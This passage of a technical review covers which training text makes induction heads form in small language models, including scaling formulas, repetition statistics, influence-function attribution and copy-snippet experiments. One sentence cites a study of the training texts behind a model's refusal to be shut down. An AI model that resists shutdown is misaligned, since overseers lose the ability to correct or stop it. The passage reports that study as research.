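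Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including six Pythia models. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986. This is partly built in, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, so B and C appear in both the predicted and observed counts. In a more demanding test, they fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. Over five such splits, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variance. Model size made no detectable difference (p = 0.97). The exact exponents are less certain, since the original version of the study estimated both at about 0.5.

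For the Pythia models, with a batch of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained the four smallest Pythia models with frequent checkpoints and located the main rise of an induction head at these steps:

| Model | Formation window (steps) |
|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1,000–1,999 |
| Pythia-31M | 0–1,199 |
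| Pythia-70M | 0–999 |
| Pythia-160M | 0–799 |

Step 390 falls inside the last three windows but long before the first. The windows end earlier in larger models, which seems to conflict with a formula that doesn't include model size. But the models with 14 million and 31 million parameters are smaller than any used to fit the formula. The windows also end when the score reaches 0.4 to 0.5, whereas the formula predicts when the score starts to rise. The score could start rising at about the same time in larger and smaller models but rise faster in the larger ones.

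The formula has no term for the kind of text, but the kind of text could still affect the onset. The Pile is much more repetitive than CC100, and all the models trained on it had the same context and the same batch size, which was larger than that of any model trained on CC100. If the Pile brought the onset forward, the fitted exponents could have absorbed the effect. Testing this would require training the same model on both collections with identical settings. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examines the related question of whether the timing carries over between training corpora and architectures in models of about a billion parameters.

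The formula may also fail for very long contexts. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that induction heads formed later at the longest contexts they tested. In the simplified tasks of Zucchet and colleagues, models with longer contexts took longer to learn to attend to the relevant token because it was harder to find. Aoyama and colleagues conjecture that in natural text, the extra tokens and repetition in longer contexts outweigh this difficulty at first, but that these benefits level off as the context grows.

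When Aoyama and colleagues varied batch size and context size, the final loss was lowest in models where induction heads appeared at an intermediate point in training, and higher where they appeared earlier or later. One likely reason is that beyond a certain size, a larger batch improves each update very little but leaves fewer updates for the same amount of text. These differences in onset came from the training settings, so they don't show whether text that makes induction heads appear earlier would help or harm the finished model.

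### How often a word recurs and what follows it

The chunk experiment controlled whether a chunk contained a repeated pair, but not how many. For finer control, Aoyama and colleagues defined frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens in a sequence that have appeared earlier in it. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens whose next token completes a pair that has also appeared before.

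Take three cells of an HTML table, and suppose that each tag is one token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | `<td>` | `5` | `</td>` | `<td>` | `7` | `</td>` | `<td>` | `5` | `</td>` |
| Seen before? | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Followed as before? | | | | no | | yes | yes | yes | no |

Five of the nine tokens are repeats, so the frequency is about 0.56. Three of those five are followed by a token that also followed an earlier occurrence, so the reliability is 0.6. The last tag counts against reliability because nothing comes after it. A longer table with a different number in every cell would still have a high frequency because its tags repeat, but every opening tag would be followed by a new number.

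To vary the two quantities, Aoyama and colleagues counted how often each token follows every other in CC100, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and generated sequences of 64 tokens from these counts. The first half of each sequence contained no repeats. In the second half, one setting controlled how often an earlier token reappeared, and another controlled how often the same token followed it as before. Within these limits, the program chose tokens according to their natural probabilities, so the word pairs resemble English although the sentences make no sense.

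In the original version of the study, they trained 50 models on different combinations, with frequencies as low as 0.01 and reliabilities as low as 0.1. Induction heads formed in one region of the grid and not in the other, and a curve from the revised version approximately separates the two:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

Combinations above the curve tend to produce induction heads. On the curve, the reliability is about 0.48 when 5% of tokens are repeats, 0.37 at a frequency of 10%, and 0.20 at 50%. The curve is only a summary, however. One of the original models formed induction heads slightly below it, at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 0.3.

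Reliability matters more than frequency. If reliability halves, frequency has to rise about sixfold for a text to stay on the curve. Repeated pairs make up 5% of tokens both in a text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5 and in a text with those values swapped, but only the first is above the curve.

The likely reason is that copying can lower the loss more in the more reliable text. The earlier successor is right half the time there but only a tenth of the time in the other text, so the model can't copy with much confidence in the latter. If a model without an induction head gave this successor a probability of 1%, learning to copy with the right degree of confidence would save about 0.16 nats per token in the more reliable text, but only 0.07 in the other.

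The generated data do not perfectly separate frequency from reliability. When a pair repeats, its second token is also a repeat, so a high reliability setting also raises the frequency. With frequency set to 0.1 and reliability to 0.9, the sampling rule would make nearly half of the tokens in the second half of a sequence repeats. Reliability still matters more than frequency. Setting frequency to 0.9 and reliability to 0.1 yields about twice as many repeated pairs as setting frequency to 0.1 and reliability to 0.3, yet no model with a reliability of 0.1 formed induction heads.

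### Where real text falls

Aoyama and colleagues also measured frequency and reliability in four public datasets. CC100 and FineWeb consist of web pages, while Dolma and the Pile mix several kinds of sources. The table gives averages for 64-token sequences, the length used in the grid, with text split into tokens by GPT-2's tokenizer. The last column gives the fitted curve's value at each dataset's frequency.

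| Dataset | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| FineWeb | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Only the Pile is above the curve. CC100 is far below it, and stays below it even in sequences of 2,048 tokens. Yet models trained on CC100 with a context of 64 tokens did form induction heads. Natural text can therefore produce induction heads even when it is below the curve, so a developer could not use the curve to decide whether a training mix is repetitive enough.

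Average repetition rates probably hide the repetition that matters most. In the generated sequences, every word had the same chance of being followed by the same word as before. In a news story, however, a first name may be followed by the same surname nearly every time, while "the" is followed by a different word almost every time. A model could learn to copy from the reliable cases even if the average is low. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether a uniform rate reasonably approximates natural language.

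The differences between the datasets suggest that the type of text matters. Longer documents alone do not seem to explain them, since Dolma has longer documents on average than the Pile but fewer repeats. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that subject matter and kind of source are responsible, but they advise caution because sequences within the Pile vary widely. They did not measure code, LaTeX or markup separately.

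The tokenizer also affects these numbers. A tokenizer with a small vocabulary breaks words into more pieces, and the pieces recur more often. In four-token sequences from the Pile, the frequency was 0.08 with GPT-2's tokenizer and 0.008 with Llama 3's. GPT-2's tokenizer uses a separate token for each space of indentation, so much of this gap may come from blank space in code. With Llama 3's tokenizer, 64-token sequences from the Pile were barely above the curve, with a frequency of 0.27 and a reliability of 0.26. Some of the apparent repetitiveness of code may therefore depend on the tokenizer.

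### Word order, categories and common words

In the last experiment, Aoyama and colleagues replaced the English word pairs with artificial ones to find out which other properties of language matter. They varied three things:

- Local dependency means that the current token affects which token is likely to come next.
- Categories are groups of tokens with similar successors, much as nouns in English tend to precede the same kinds of word.
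- The overall distribution of tokens was either uniform, bell-shaped (Gaussian) or Zipfian.

Without local dependency, all tokens have the same likely successors, so separate categories are impossible. That leaves nine combinations. Aoyama and colleagues trained a model on each of them at three levels of repetition. Judged by the prefix-matching score, the results were:

| Frequency and reliability | Combinations that produced induction heads |
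|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | None |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | Only the Zipfian one with local dependency and categories |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | All six with local dependency |

By this measure, both repetition and local dependency were necessary. Categories and a Zipfian distribution made a difference only close to the boundary. This finding rests on a single combination at a single level of repetition, though it held for every measure that Aoyama and colleagues tried. English has categories and a Zipfian distribution, which might help explain why web text with modest repetition still produces induction heads. Very repetitive formats, such as server logs, would probably be so far above the boundary that neither property would matter.

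The finding about local dependency is less secure. Aoyama and colleagues also measured how much each head's output directly raised the score of the correct token, and how well the whole model predicted that token. By these measures, copying developed without local dependency when repetition was high. One possible reason is that the rule that made pairs repeat also made each token in the generated sequences depend on earlier ones, even though the underlying table of successors did not.

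That does not explain why the prefix-matching score stayed low while the other measures rose. Aoyama and colleagues have no explanation either, though they suggest that some heads may copy by a different mechanism that the usual attention pattern does not reveal. The opposite mismatch occurred in the experiment with English word pairs, where the heads had very high prefix-matching scores but contributed only moderately to the correct prediction when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. Researchers who track only the prefix-matching score could therefore misjudge how much copying a model has learned from its training mix.

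## Tracing a head back to its training documents, and retraining without them

The experiments so far start with a property of the text and measure which heads form. Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) instead started with a head and searched for the training text that had helped to form it. They used influence functions, which estimate how a measured quantity would change if one training example counted slightly more. They then retrained the models without learning from the examples with the highest estimated influence, or with extra copies of them. The claim that LaTeX and XML speed up the formation of induction heads comes from this study.

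### How an influence function works

Suppose that training has finished and the average loss over all the training data, R, is at a minimum. The gradient of R, written ∇R, lists its slope with respect to each weight, and at a minimum every slope is zero. Now let one example z count slightly more, by adding its own loss L(z), multiplied by a small number ε, to the average. The weights move to a new minimum, where

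∇R + ε∇L(z) = 0

Close to the old minimum, ∇R is roughly H × (change in weights). H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Substituting this into the first equation gives

change in weights ≈ −ε × H⁻¹∇L(z)

The last step converts a change in the weights into a change in some quantity f that depends on them, such as a head's score. Multiplying by the gradient of f and dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

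influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Suppose a model has a single weight w, an average loss of (w − 3)² and a training example whose own loss is (w − 5)². Training settles at w = 3, where the curvature of the average loss is 2 and the slope of the example's loss is −4, so the example's influence on w is −(−4)/2 = 2. If we add 0.01 times the example's loss to the average loss, the formula gives a new w of 3.02, and the exact value is 3.0198. If a head's score rises by 0.1 for each unit of w, the example's influence on the score is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

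Researchers usually choose the loss on some test text as f, to find the training examples that affect the model's predictions there. Chen and colleagues instead chose a function of one head. For an induction head, they gave the model a repeated block of random tokens. At each position, they found the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and the token that followed it. Their f is how much the head's output directly raises the model's score for that following token. For a previous-token head, f is the head's average attention to the token before the current one. A positive influence therefore means giving the example more weight should strengthen the head.

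They also restricted the calculation to the head's own weights. An induction head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine where it attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. For previous-token heads, they used only the query and key matrices.

This restriction means the calculation requires much less computation, but it leaves out indirect effects. A document that helps the previous-token head form also helps the induction head that depends on it, and the induction head's scores do not include that help. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that adding up influence along the whole circuit would mix the two heads' effects together.

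### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian is too large to use directly. In Pythia-14M, one head's query and key matrices contain 8,192 weights, so the Hessian for those weights alone has about 67 million entries. Chen and colleagues approximated it with a method called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which works in two steps:

1. It assumes that the inputs to a weight matrix are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. The Hessian then splits into two small matrices, one for how the inputs vary together (128 by 128 in this case) and one for how the output gradients vary together (64 by 64). Inverting these two small matrices is enough to invert the whole.
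2. The independence assumption finds roughly the right directions of curvature but often the wrong amounts. EK-FAC therefore keeps the directions and measures the curvature along each one from the gradients of individual examples.

The query and key matrices share one approximation, because attention depends on their product. The value and output matrices each have their own, and the head's influence score is the sum of the three parts.

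*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) had earlier used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It considered only the weights in the MLP layers and measured how training texts affected the model's outputs, not how they affected its attention heads.

### What the scores mean before training has finished

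The derivation requires the model to be at a minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upwards in every direction around that point. An induction head forms long before that. In Pythia-14M, the formation window ends about 1.4% of the way through training, while the loss is still falling. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that these conditions rarely hold in modern deep learning, even at the end of training.

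When the loss is flat or curves downwards in some direction, the original formula is undefined or meaningless. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the usual fix. Researchers replace the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, and add a small positive constant, called damping, so that they can invert it. The new formula estimates a different quantity, which is how the model would respond to an example if it had to stay close to its current predictions and weights. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), influence functions for neural networks match this quantity much better than they match the result of retraining without the example.

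Grosse and colleagues expected the estimate to miss some important events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits, because it describes only small changes around the current weights.

The formula also describes a model that settles into a new optimum, whereas an example in a real training run causes one update. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, compared the two kinds of influence in a simple image classifier, for which they could calculate both accurately. Ranking the training examples by each kind of influence gave nearly uncorrelated results. Other methods follow the actual sequence of updates, but most assume plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's update according to its past gradients. When Deng and colleagues accounted for AdamW in a GPT-2 model, the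 correlation between estimated and true influence rose from 0.37 to 0.73.

The influence scores are best used to choose candidate documents, and retraining without them gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues obtained similar rankings when they repeated the procedure with different random seeds, but that doesn't show the rankings are correct.

### Deleting and duplicating the top-scoring text

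Chen and colleagues tracked one induction head and one previous-token head in each of the four retrained Pythia models. For each head, they scored every training sequence from the stretch of training in which it formed. A sequence is 2,048 tokens long, so it may hold several short documents or part of a long one.

| Model | Previous-token window (steps) | Induction window (steps) | Sequences scored for the induction head | Sequences selected |
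|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0–1,199 | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia-31M | 0–1,099 | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 |
| Pythia-70M | 0–899 | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia-160M | 0–699 | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 (80,000 for deletion) |

The previous-token window ends first in every model, as one would expect if the induction head depends on the previous-token head. The order was reversed in Bietti and colleagues' simplified model.

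For deletion, they set the gradients of the selected sequences to zero, so the model processed these sequences without learning from them. For duplication, they inserted extra copies at a single point, such as step 900 for Pythia-14M. At Pythia's batch size, 100,000 sequences fill about 98 batches. They also deleted or duplicated the same number of random sequences as controls. This control matters for duplication because any extra copies add repetition across training.

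Deleting the selected sequences weakened or delayed both kinds of head, and duplicating those sequences made the heads form sooner. Deleting random sequences had almost no effect, and duplicating random sequences had less effect than duplicating the selected ones. In Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the induction score dropped briefly after the extra copies were added, then rose faster than usual.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the tracked head in Pythia-14M was copying by switching it off while the model completed a random three-token pattern from earlier in the text. The training runs ranked in the same order by the resulting drop in the correct token's score as by the prefix-matching score. The interventions had therefore changed both where the head attended and what it contributed to predictions.

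These runs are much stronger evidence than the influence scores alone. The comparison with random sequences shows that the method found text that matters more than average for these heads, despite the doubts about the formula. All the runs kept Pythia's random seed and data order, which makes them easy to compare but does not show how much the effect would vary between seeds.

### The selected text changes the timing more than the outcome

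In most cases, the models trained with sequences deleted or duplicated ended up with scores similar to those of the normal models. Deleting the top 10% of sequences removed about half of the total estimated positive influence on the head, but the head usually still formed.

The influential sequences were also spread evenly through training, so the abrupt rise in the induction score did not coincide with a sudden supply of suitable text. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing the influential sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential sequences from earlier or later in the window. All the replacements worked better than random sequences.

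In another test, they masked 95% of the sequences in the window, and the induction head kept developing. This left about 51 sequences in each batch of 1,024. If those are a fair sample of the corpus, the average update still points in the same direction, though with more noise. The result suggests that nearly any small sample of the Pile contains the signal for induction.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the signal accumulates steadily until the head forms, and that influential text makes it form sooner because it carries more of that signal. This fits Olsson and colleagues' finding that the phase change occurs even in models trained only on books. Steady accumulation does not fully explain why the rise is abrupt. The experiments with artificial data suggest that the parts of the circuit help one another develop once each has begun to work.

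### Is it the LaTeX and XML?

The claim about formats comes from reading the highest-ranked sequences. Chen and colleagues print examples from the top 0.1% for Pythia-14M, each with a label:

| Label | What the sequence contains |
|---|---|
| XML | Colour settings for a computer terminal, each with a long and nearly identical string of encoded data |
| Code | A short class in the programming language PHP |
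| LaTeX | A question and answer about topology, with formulas in LaTeX |
| Database | Records of degree programmes at a Romanian university, each containing the same long web link |
| Logs | What appears to be assembly code, with long function names that recur |
| Meaningless | The letters "Aczg" over and over |

Nearly all of these are repetitive, but it is hard to tell from the labels where the repetition comes from. In the XML example, the tags repeat, but most of the text is Base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Each setting contains almost the same Base64 string as the one before. An XML file with the same tags and varied contents would contain far less repeated text to copy. The LaTeX example is mostly English prose laid out like a question-and-answer website, so it may resemble the scientific papers in the Pile only in its formulas.

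A handful of examples also cannot show that a format is overrepresented. The top 0.1% of the sequences scored for Pythia-14M contains 1,024 sequences. LaTeX papers make up 8.96% of the Pile, so about 92 of those sequences should come from LaTeX papers even if format has no effect. Code from GitHub should account for about 78. To show that LaTeX matters, one would have to count the top-ranked sequences from each source and compare the counts with these expected numbers. Chen and colleagues inspected examples but did not report such counts. The choice of formats also seems to have been fairly loose, since their abstract on a conference web page mentions LaTeX and HTML, while the paper's abstract mentions LaTeX and XML.

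The test used to calculate influence may also favour certain kinds of text. The test is a repeated random block of tokens, and the "Aczg" sequence looks almost the same. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) warns that influence scores based on single test examples can favour text with a similar surface form over text with a similar meaning. Favouring surface patterns is partly appropriate for an induction head, because the head copies tokens regardless of what they mean. But less obvious sources of the same skill, such as a novel that keeps returning to the same characters, might rank too low for their total contribution.

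*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) describes this limitation more generally. The method identifies influential examples but is less helpful for explaining which shared properties make them influential.

### Is it only repetition?

If every top-ranked sequence is repetitive, a simple count of repeated phrases might find the same text without influence functions. Chen and colleagues tested this by inserting more closely matched control sequences, which contained the same bigrams and trigrams as the selected ones and matched them in domain and entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. The selected sequences still had the strongest effect. The comparison appears only as curves in a figure, so it is hard to say how much stronger the effect was.

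This result supports the method but weakens the claim about formats. If control text from the same domains had a smaller effect, the domain cannot explain the whole effect. Two XML files may differ greatly in their influence on an induction head. However, the control may not have matched every kind of repetition. Bigrams can repeat equally often in two texts but at different distances or with different reliability.

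Chen and colleagues ranked the sequences again, using a test that measures where the head attends but not what it does with the token it finds. Inserting the top sequences from this ranking had a weaker effect. Text that helps an induction head form therefore seems to train it both to find the right token and to pass it on.

### Generating repetitive text from templates

Chen and colleagues then tried to produce useful text without searching the corpus. They gave the top 2,000 sequences for Pythia-14M to the large language model DeepSeek-V3 and asked it to describe their structure while ignoring their subject matter. This produced about 900 templates. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a small program for each template to generate new sequences. The table gives the induction head's score at the end of the formation window.

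| Model | Sequences inserted | Ordinary training | With generated text | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| Pythia-31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |
| Pythia-160M, with templates from its own top sequences | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.521 | +2.6% |

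The score rose modestly in every model, which suggests that structure can help even when the content is artificial. In Pythia-14M, most of the rise takes place between steps 1,200 and 2,000. If the score climbed evenly from 0.1 to 0.432 over those 800 steps, a gain of 0.053 would equal the gain from about 130 steps of ordinary training. The inserted text amounted to 98 batches. In Pythia-160M, about ten batches of generated text produced a similar gain, so the inserted text had a larger effect per batch.

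In Pythia-160M, templates made from the model's own top sequences produced only a quarter of the gain that the Pythia-14M templates did. Chen and colleagues take the success of the Pythia-14M templates in larger models as evidence that the same structures drive the heads at every size, but if so, the two sets should have worked about equally well. The larger model's top sequences may be harder to reduce to templates, or the difference may be due to chance. Whatever the reason, a small model seems to be a usable guide to text for a somewhat larger one, and using it takes little compute.

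They also compared the generated text with natural top-ranked text in Pythia-14M. The generated text worked better with 12,500 to 50,000 inserted sequences, but the natural text worked better with 100,000. They attribute this to the templates running out of variety. Each of the 900 templates supplies about 14 sequences when 12,500 are inserted, and about 111 when 100,000 are inserted. They did not test this explanation by changing the number of templates, but it is consistent with the artificial experiments in which varied data led to more general copying.

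Natural text worked better when it was spread over steps 900 to 1,400 than when it was inserted all at once. For the generated text, neither schedule was consistently better.

The additional copying did not seem to harm other abilities. In three Pythia models, the loss on Wikipedia text and on factual questions followed almost the same course with and without the inserted text. These are small models with little factual knowledge to lose, so the test might miss harm that would appear in a larger model.

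### Did the heads improve in-context learning?

Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of Wikipedia articles minus the average loss over the first 50 tokens. The model gained more from the context when duplication strengthened the induction heads and less when deletion weakened them. They describe this as direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning.

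The design goes further than switching off a head in a finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that such an ablation shows only that an ability depends on the head at that checkpoint, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. Chen and colleagues changed the training text, so they could observe the head and the ability as they developed.

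However, they changed the text and not the head itself, and they accept that hidden common causes remain possible. For example, repetitive text could strengthen induction heads and separately improve the use of context through other parts of the model, and the two measures would still rise together. A sharper test would duplicate the same sequences while preventing induction heads from forming, perhaps with the attention penalty that Aoyama and Wilcox used. If the loss-based measure no longer improved, the heads would probably have caused the original improvement.

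The experiment did not measure few-shot accuracy, which might not improve in the same way.

### One head is not the whole circuit

The text that influenced one induction head in Pythia-14M also influenced the others. The top 100,000 sequences for the tracked head had influence scores about ten times higher for other induction heads than for most non-induction heads. Deleting or duplicating these sequences also changed the other induction heads. This suggests that the method found text that promotes copying in general.

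After an intervention in Pythia-160M, the score of one induction head fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. In Pythia-14M, the largest change for any head was about 0.1, and most heads changed in the same direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models have spare heads that can compensate, but they did not investigate this in detail. If they are right, a fall in one head's score overstates how much copying ability the model has lost.

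In larger models, the set of heads responsible for copying also changes during normal training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compares the induction heads present when copying first appears with those in the finished model. In Pythia 1B and two OLMo models, only about a third of all the induction heads found across the two stages were present at both. One of the OLMo models simply gained heads over time. In Pythia 1B, some of the early induction heads came to attend mostly to the first token of the text, and switching them off no longer affected copying. Tracing the training text behind an early head could therefore explain how copying began without explaining the heads that the finished model uses.

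### Larger models without retraining

Chen and colleagues also calculated influence scores for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. This took 80 and 384 GPU-hours respectively, compared with about 12 for Pythia-14M. They did not retrain either model, so these results show which text the formula selects but not whether that text affects the heads.

The top-ranked text repeats in less obvious ways than the Pythia examples. It includes an alphabetical word list, a numbered list of television episodes, a table of monthly figures, search phrases for the same medicine with one letter changed each time, and fragments of web-page styling. Many of these repeat a pattern with different tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that induction heads in larger models respond to more abstract repetition.

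A study by Grosse and colleagues offers some independent support for this. They asked which training texts influenced a model's refusal to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts mostly shared words with the refusal, while for a model with 52 billion, they shared themes such as loneliness and survival. But that study concerned whole outputs. The OLMo-2 models also learned from a different corpus than Pythia did, so the change from encoded strings to word lists and tables could reflect the text available to each model as much as its size.

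## Adding copy patterns to training text, and taking parallel phrases out

The retraining experiments on Pythia did not test few-shot accuracy, so they don't show whether text that strengthens induction heads also helps a model learn tasks from examples. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *What Matters More for In-Context Learning under Matched Compute Budgets*, investigated this by mixing pure copying exercises into natural text. Other researchers instead either disrupted phrases that share a template or removed the training signal from tokens the model could have copied.

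### Random spans repeated forwards or backwards

Each exercise is a 41-token snippet made up of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens in the original or reverse order. With three tokens instead of 20, a forward snippet might read "lamp seven blue lamp seven blue" and a backward one "lamp seven blue blue seven lamp". An induction head can predict the second half of a forward snippet. The backward snippets are a control because they also repeat their tokens, but predicting the second half requires a different rule.

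Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. At each size, one model saw only natural text from the deduplicated Pile, one also saw forward snippets, one saw backward snippets, and one saw both kinds equally often. Before each natural sequence, the program inserted a snippet with probability

m(t) = 0.5 × (1 − t/T)

where t is the number of natural tokens so far and T is the token budget for the whole run. Training therefore starts with about one snippet for every two natural sequences, and the rate then falls steadily towards zero. The intention was to give the model practice at copying early and leave the end of training to natural text. All models of the same size had the same number of updates and the same number of tokens per update, so this is a comparison at matched compute.

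### Few-shot accuracy did not improve

Sabry and Belz used two groups of few-shot tests. The first has 14 standard benchmarks, with three examples in each prompt. The second has 19 function-style tasks, in which the model sees ten examples and has to work out a simple rule, such as writing a word in capitals or naming the first item in a list. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Tests | Model size | Natural text only | Forward snippets | Backward snippets | Both kinds |
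|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmarks | 0.13B | 22.7 | 21.9 | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Standard benchmarks | 0.5B | 23.6 | 23.9 | 22.8 | 23.3 |
| Standard benchmarks | 1B | 24.2 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 24.3 |
| Function-style tasks | 0.13B | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Function-style tasks | 0.5B | 9.6 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| Function-style tasks | 1B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 14.9 |

The models score nearly the same on the standard benchmarks, but most of these benchmarks are too hard for models this small. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, every model scored between 26% and 28%, where guessing gives 25%. When scores are this close to chance, a benefit or a harm might not show up.

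The function-style tasks are more informative at 1B, where the model trained only on natural text has a clear lead. About four-fifths of its lead over the forward-snippet model comes from five tasks, three about changing the case of letters and two about naming the first item in a list. When the list had three items, the natural-only model was right 69.4% of the time and the forward-snippet model 52.4%. Practice at copying did not help on this task, even though the answer is a word already in the prompt. An induction head alone cannot solve it, because the model has to choose the word by its place in the list, while an induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and repeats what followed it.

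Shuffling the answers in the examples did not lower accuracy for the smallest models (0.13B), so they were hardly using the examples to learn the rule, and their scores are weak evidence about in-context learning. The averages at every size cover three random seeds, but in the few-shot tests these seem to be different choices of prompt examples, not separate training runs, so it is unclear how much a second run of the same model would have differed.

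The snippets also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. At 0.13B, perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was 21.8 for the natural-only model and 25.8 with forward snippets. At 1B, the figures were 14.1 and 14.9. The increase in loss therefore shrank from 0.17 to 0.06 nats.

### Stronger heads, and what "earlier" means

Sabry and Belz looked for copying heads using a version of the prefix-matching score on random spans of 500 tokens, much longer than the spans in training. They report that when the training text included snippets, induction heads appeared in earlier layers of the two smaller models, by about three layers at 0.13B and two at 0.5B. They measured only the finished models, so the experiment does not show whether the heads formed sooner in training.

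The number of copying heads rose only slightly with the snippets, and only in the smaller models. Sabry and Belz took the highest-scoring head in each layer and counted how many of these had a measurable copying score. At 0.13B, the natural-only model had three and the model with both kinds of snippet had five. At 0.5B, they had seven and eight, respectively. At 1B, the natural-only model had 12 and the forward-snippet model had six. The natural-only model's first strong copying heads also appeared in an earlier layer than those of the other 1B models.

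More snippets did not always produce more heads either. In a separate trial at 0.13B, two heads scored above 0.5 after training on natural text. Adding forward snippets at an initial rate of 25% or 50% produced three such heads, but a rate of 100% produced only one.

No model had heads for copying backwards, even when all its snippets ran backwards. The highest score for such a head was about 0.04. These heads may never have formed, or may have formed early and faded as the snippets became rarer.

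### A visible head and a needed head

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, because analysing the weights of large models is much harder. This test can show that a head is visible, meaning that it has the expected attention pattern on a test sequence. An ablation is required to show that the head is needed for a task, meaning that the model does worse at that task without it.

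A model may not need a visible induction head. Other heads may do the same job, the head may attend to the right token without passing much on, or the task may not involve copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares eight small open models, whose best induction heads all scored between 0.87 and 0.98. Switching off the best head clearly reduced the ability to complete copied sequences in three of the models, but had weak or non-significant effects in the GPT-2 family. Across all eight, models with higher top scores tended to benefit more from context, but with so few models the correlation was not significant (0.57, p = 0.14).

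The task matters as well. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences that they had to learn to predict from context. When all their induction heads were switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

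Models can also copy using heads that prefix-matching scores miss. Before choosing their main method, Şahin and colleagues tried to prevent copying by penalising the usual attention pattern during training. The prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still repeat random sequences because its heads attended one position later and got the information there. The models that Aoyama and Wilcox trained with a similar penalty may therefore have kept some copying ability that the scores missed.

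Sabry and Belz tested whether their models depended on the heads by switching off the top 2% in each layer. No layer had more than 24 heads, so this came to one head per layer. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on the function-style tasks. The figures in brackets give the change when the same number of randomly chosen heads were switched off instead.

| Training text | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
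|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
| Forward snippets | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
| Backward snippets | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| Both kinds | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

The natural-only model lost the most at every size. At 0.13B, switching off random heads appeared to raise its accuracy by 17%, but its accuracy started at only 5.3%, so the change is less than one percentage point and probably noise. The results for the 1B models are more reliable.

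Sabry and Belz conclude that the natural-only model relies on a few essential heads, while the snippets produced spare heads that can replace one another. That is plausible, but the ablation allows a simpler explanation. It removed 30 heads from each 1B model, regardless of their copying scores. Twelve of those heads had a measurable copying score in the natural-only model, compared with six in the forward-snippet model, so the natural-only model may have lost more accuracy because it lost more copying heads. Switching off the same number of strong copying heads in each model would help distinguish the two explanations.

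These heads also account for only part of the natural-only model's lead. Without them, its accuracy falls by 19.5% to about 16.1%, which is still higher than the 15.2% of the best snippet model with all its heads intact.

### How much natural text the snippets displaced

At matched compute, each snippet displaces some natural text. Sabry and Belz accept that this displacement may explain some of their results, but they do not report its size. The planned schedule injects snippets at an average rate of 25%, or one for every four natural sequences. If each snippet takes the place of one natural sequence, snippets fill about a fifth of the training slots.

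The true share would be a little higher, because the schedule counts only natural tokens and the run would end before the rate reached zero. Let x be the amount of natural text seen by the end, as a share of the budget. Natural text and snippets together have to fill the budget, so

x + 0.5 × (x − x²/2) = 1

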